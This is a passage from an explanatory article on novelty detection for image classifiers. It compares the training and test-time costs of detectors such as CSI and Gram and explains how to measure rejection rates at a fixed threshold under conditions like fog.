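This test can also miss a problem that full-spectrum testing would catch. Suppose a detector rejects any image with an outlier score above 0.40, and fog raises every score by 0.20. A dog image's score rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and a teapot image's from 0.60 to 0.80. The teapot still ranks higher, so AUROC is unchanged, but the detector now rejects the dog. A user therefore needs to test the detector's decisions at the fixed threshold as well as its ranking.

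### What the training and the extra passes cost

Shifting-transformation learning takes a lot of computation to train. Each step applies every setting of every chosen transformation to a batch of 64 photographs. For CIFAR-10, the search selected three transformations with four settings each, so one step processes 64 × 12 = 768 images. Mohseni and colleagues trained for 800 epochs, while Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier for 100, so the network processes roughly 96 times as many images. The search for the transformations requires further computation.

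CSI also enlarges its batches, since every photograph appears in two views at four angles. Zhang and colleagues could not run it on ImageNet with two 24-gigabyte graphics cards. Training with one corrupted or blended copy of each clean image needs much less computation, only about doubling the work per epoch.

The cost at test time recurs with every image. Mohseni and colleagues timed several detectors for CIFAR-10 on the same equal mixture of five outlier sets, using one graphics card:

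| Detector | Time | Relative to ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 9.3 s | 1.0 |
| Real outlier exposure | 9.3 s | 1.0 |
| CSI, single image | 18.7 s | 2.0 |
| Rotation prediction | 39.1 s | 4.2 |
| Shifting-transformation learning, all heads | 76.3 s | 8.2 |
| CSI, averaged | 163.2 s | 17.5 |
| Gram | 323.9 s | 34.8 |

Averaging over four rotations means running the network four times, so it should increase CSI's computation at test time about fourfold. The measured increase was almost ninefold, probably because the averaged version also uses other altered copies and compares each with the training images. Outlier exposure adds no computation at test time, and training on corrupted or blended outliers shouldn't either if the developer scores images by their class probabilities.

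CSI's distance score also requires storing features of the training images. Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors of this kind are vulnerable to privacy attacks, a particular concern with medical scans.

### What to measure before relying on a refusal

Users can't work out from AUROC alone how many images someone will have to review. Suppose a system receives 10,000 photographs a day, 200 of them novel, and its threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of clean familiar images and 40% of novel ones. If all the familiar photographs are clean, it rejects 490 of them along with 120 novel ones, so about one rejected image in five is novel. It accepts the other 80 novel images. If a tenth of the familiar photographs are foggy and the system rejects 40% of those, it rejects 833 familiar photographs in total, and only about one rejected image in eight is novel.

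A user should fix the threshold first, then measure the refusal rate separately for each condition the system will meet, such as fog, poor light or a tilted camera. With 200 images per condition, a measured refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Narrowing that to 1 point takes about 1,800 images per condition.

The user also needs to know how often the system is wrong when it does answer, which includes misclassifications of familiar images. Some novelty detectors don't help catch these errors. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, the classifier's top probability separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 84.8%, while the Gram detector scored 50.0%, which is chance. A system that uses a detector like Gram also needs a check on the classifier's confidence, and the two thresholds have to be tested together because each adds refusals.
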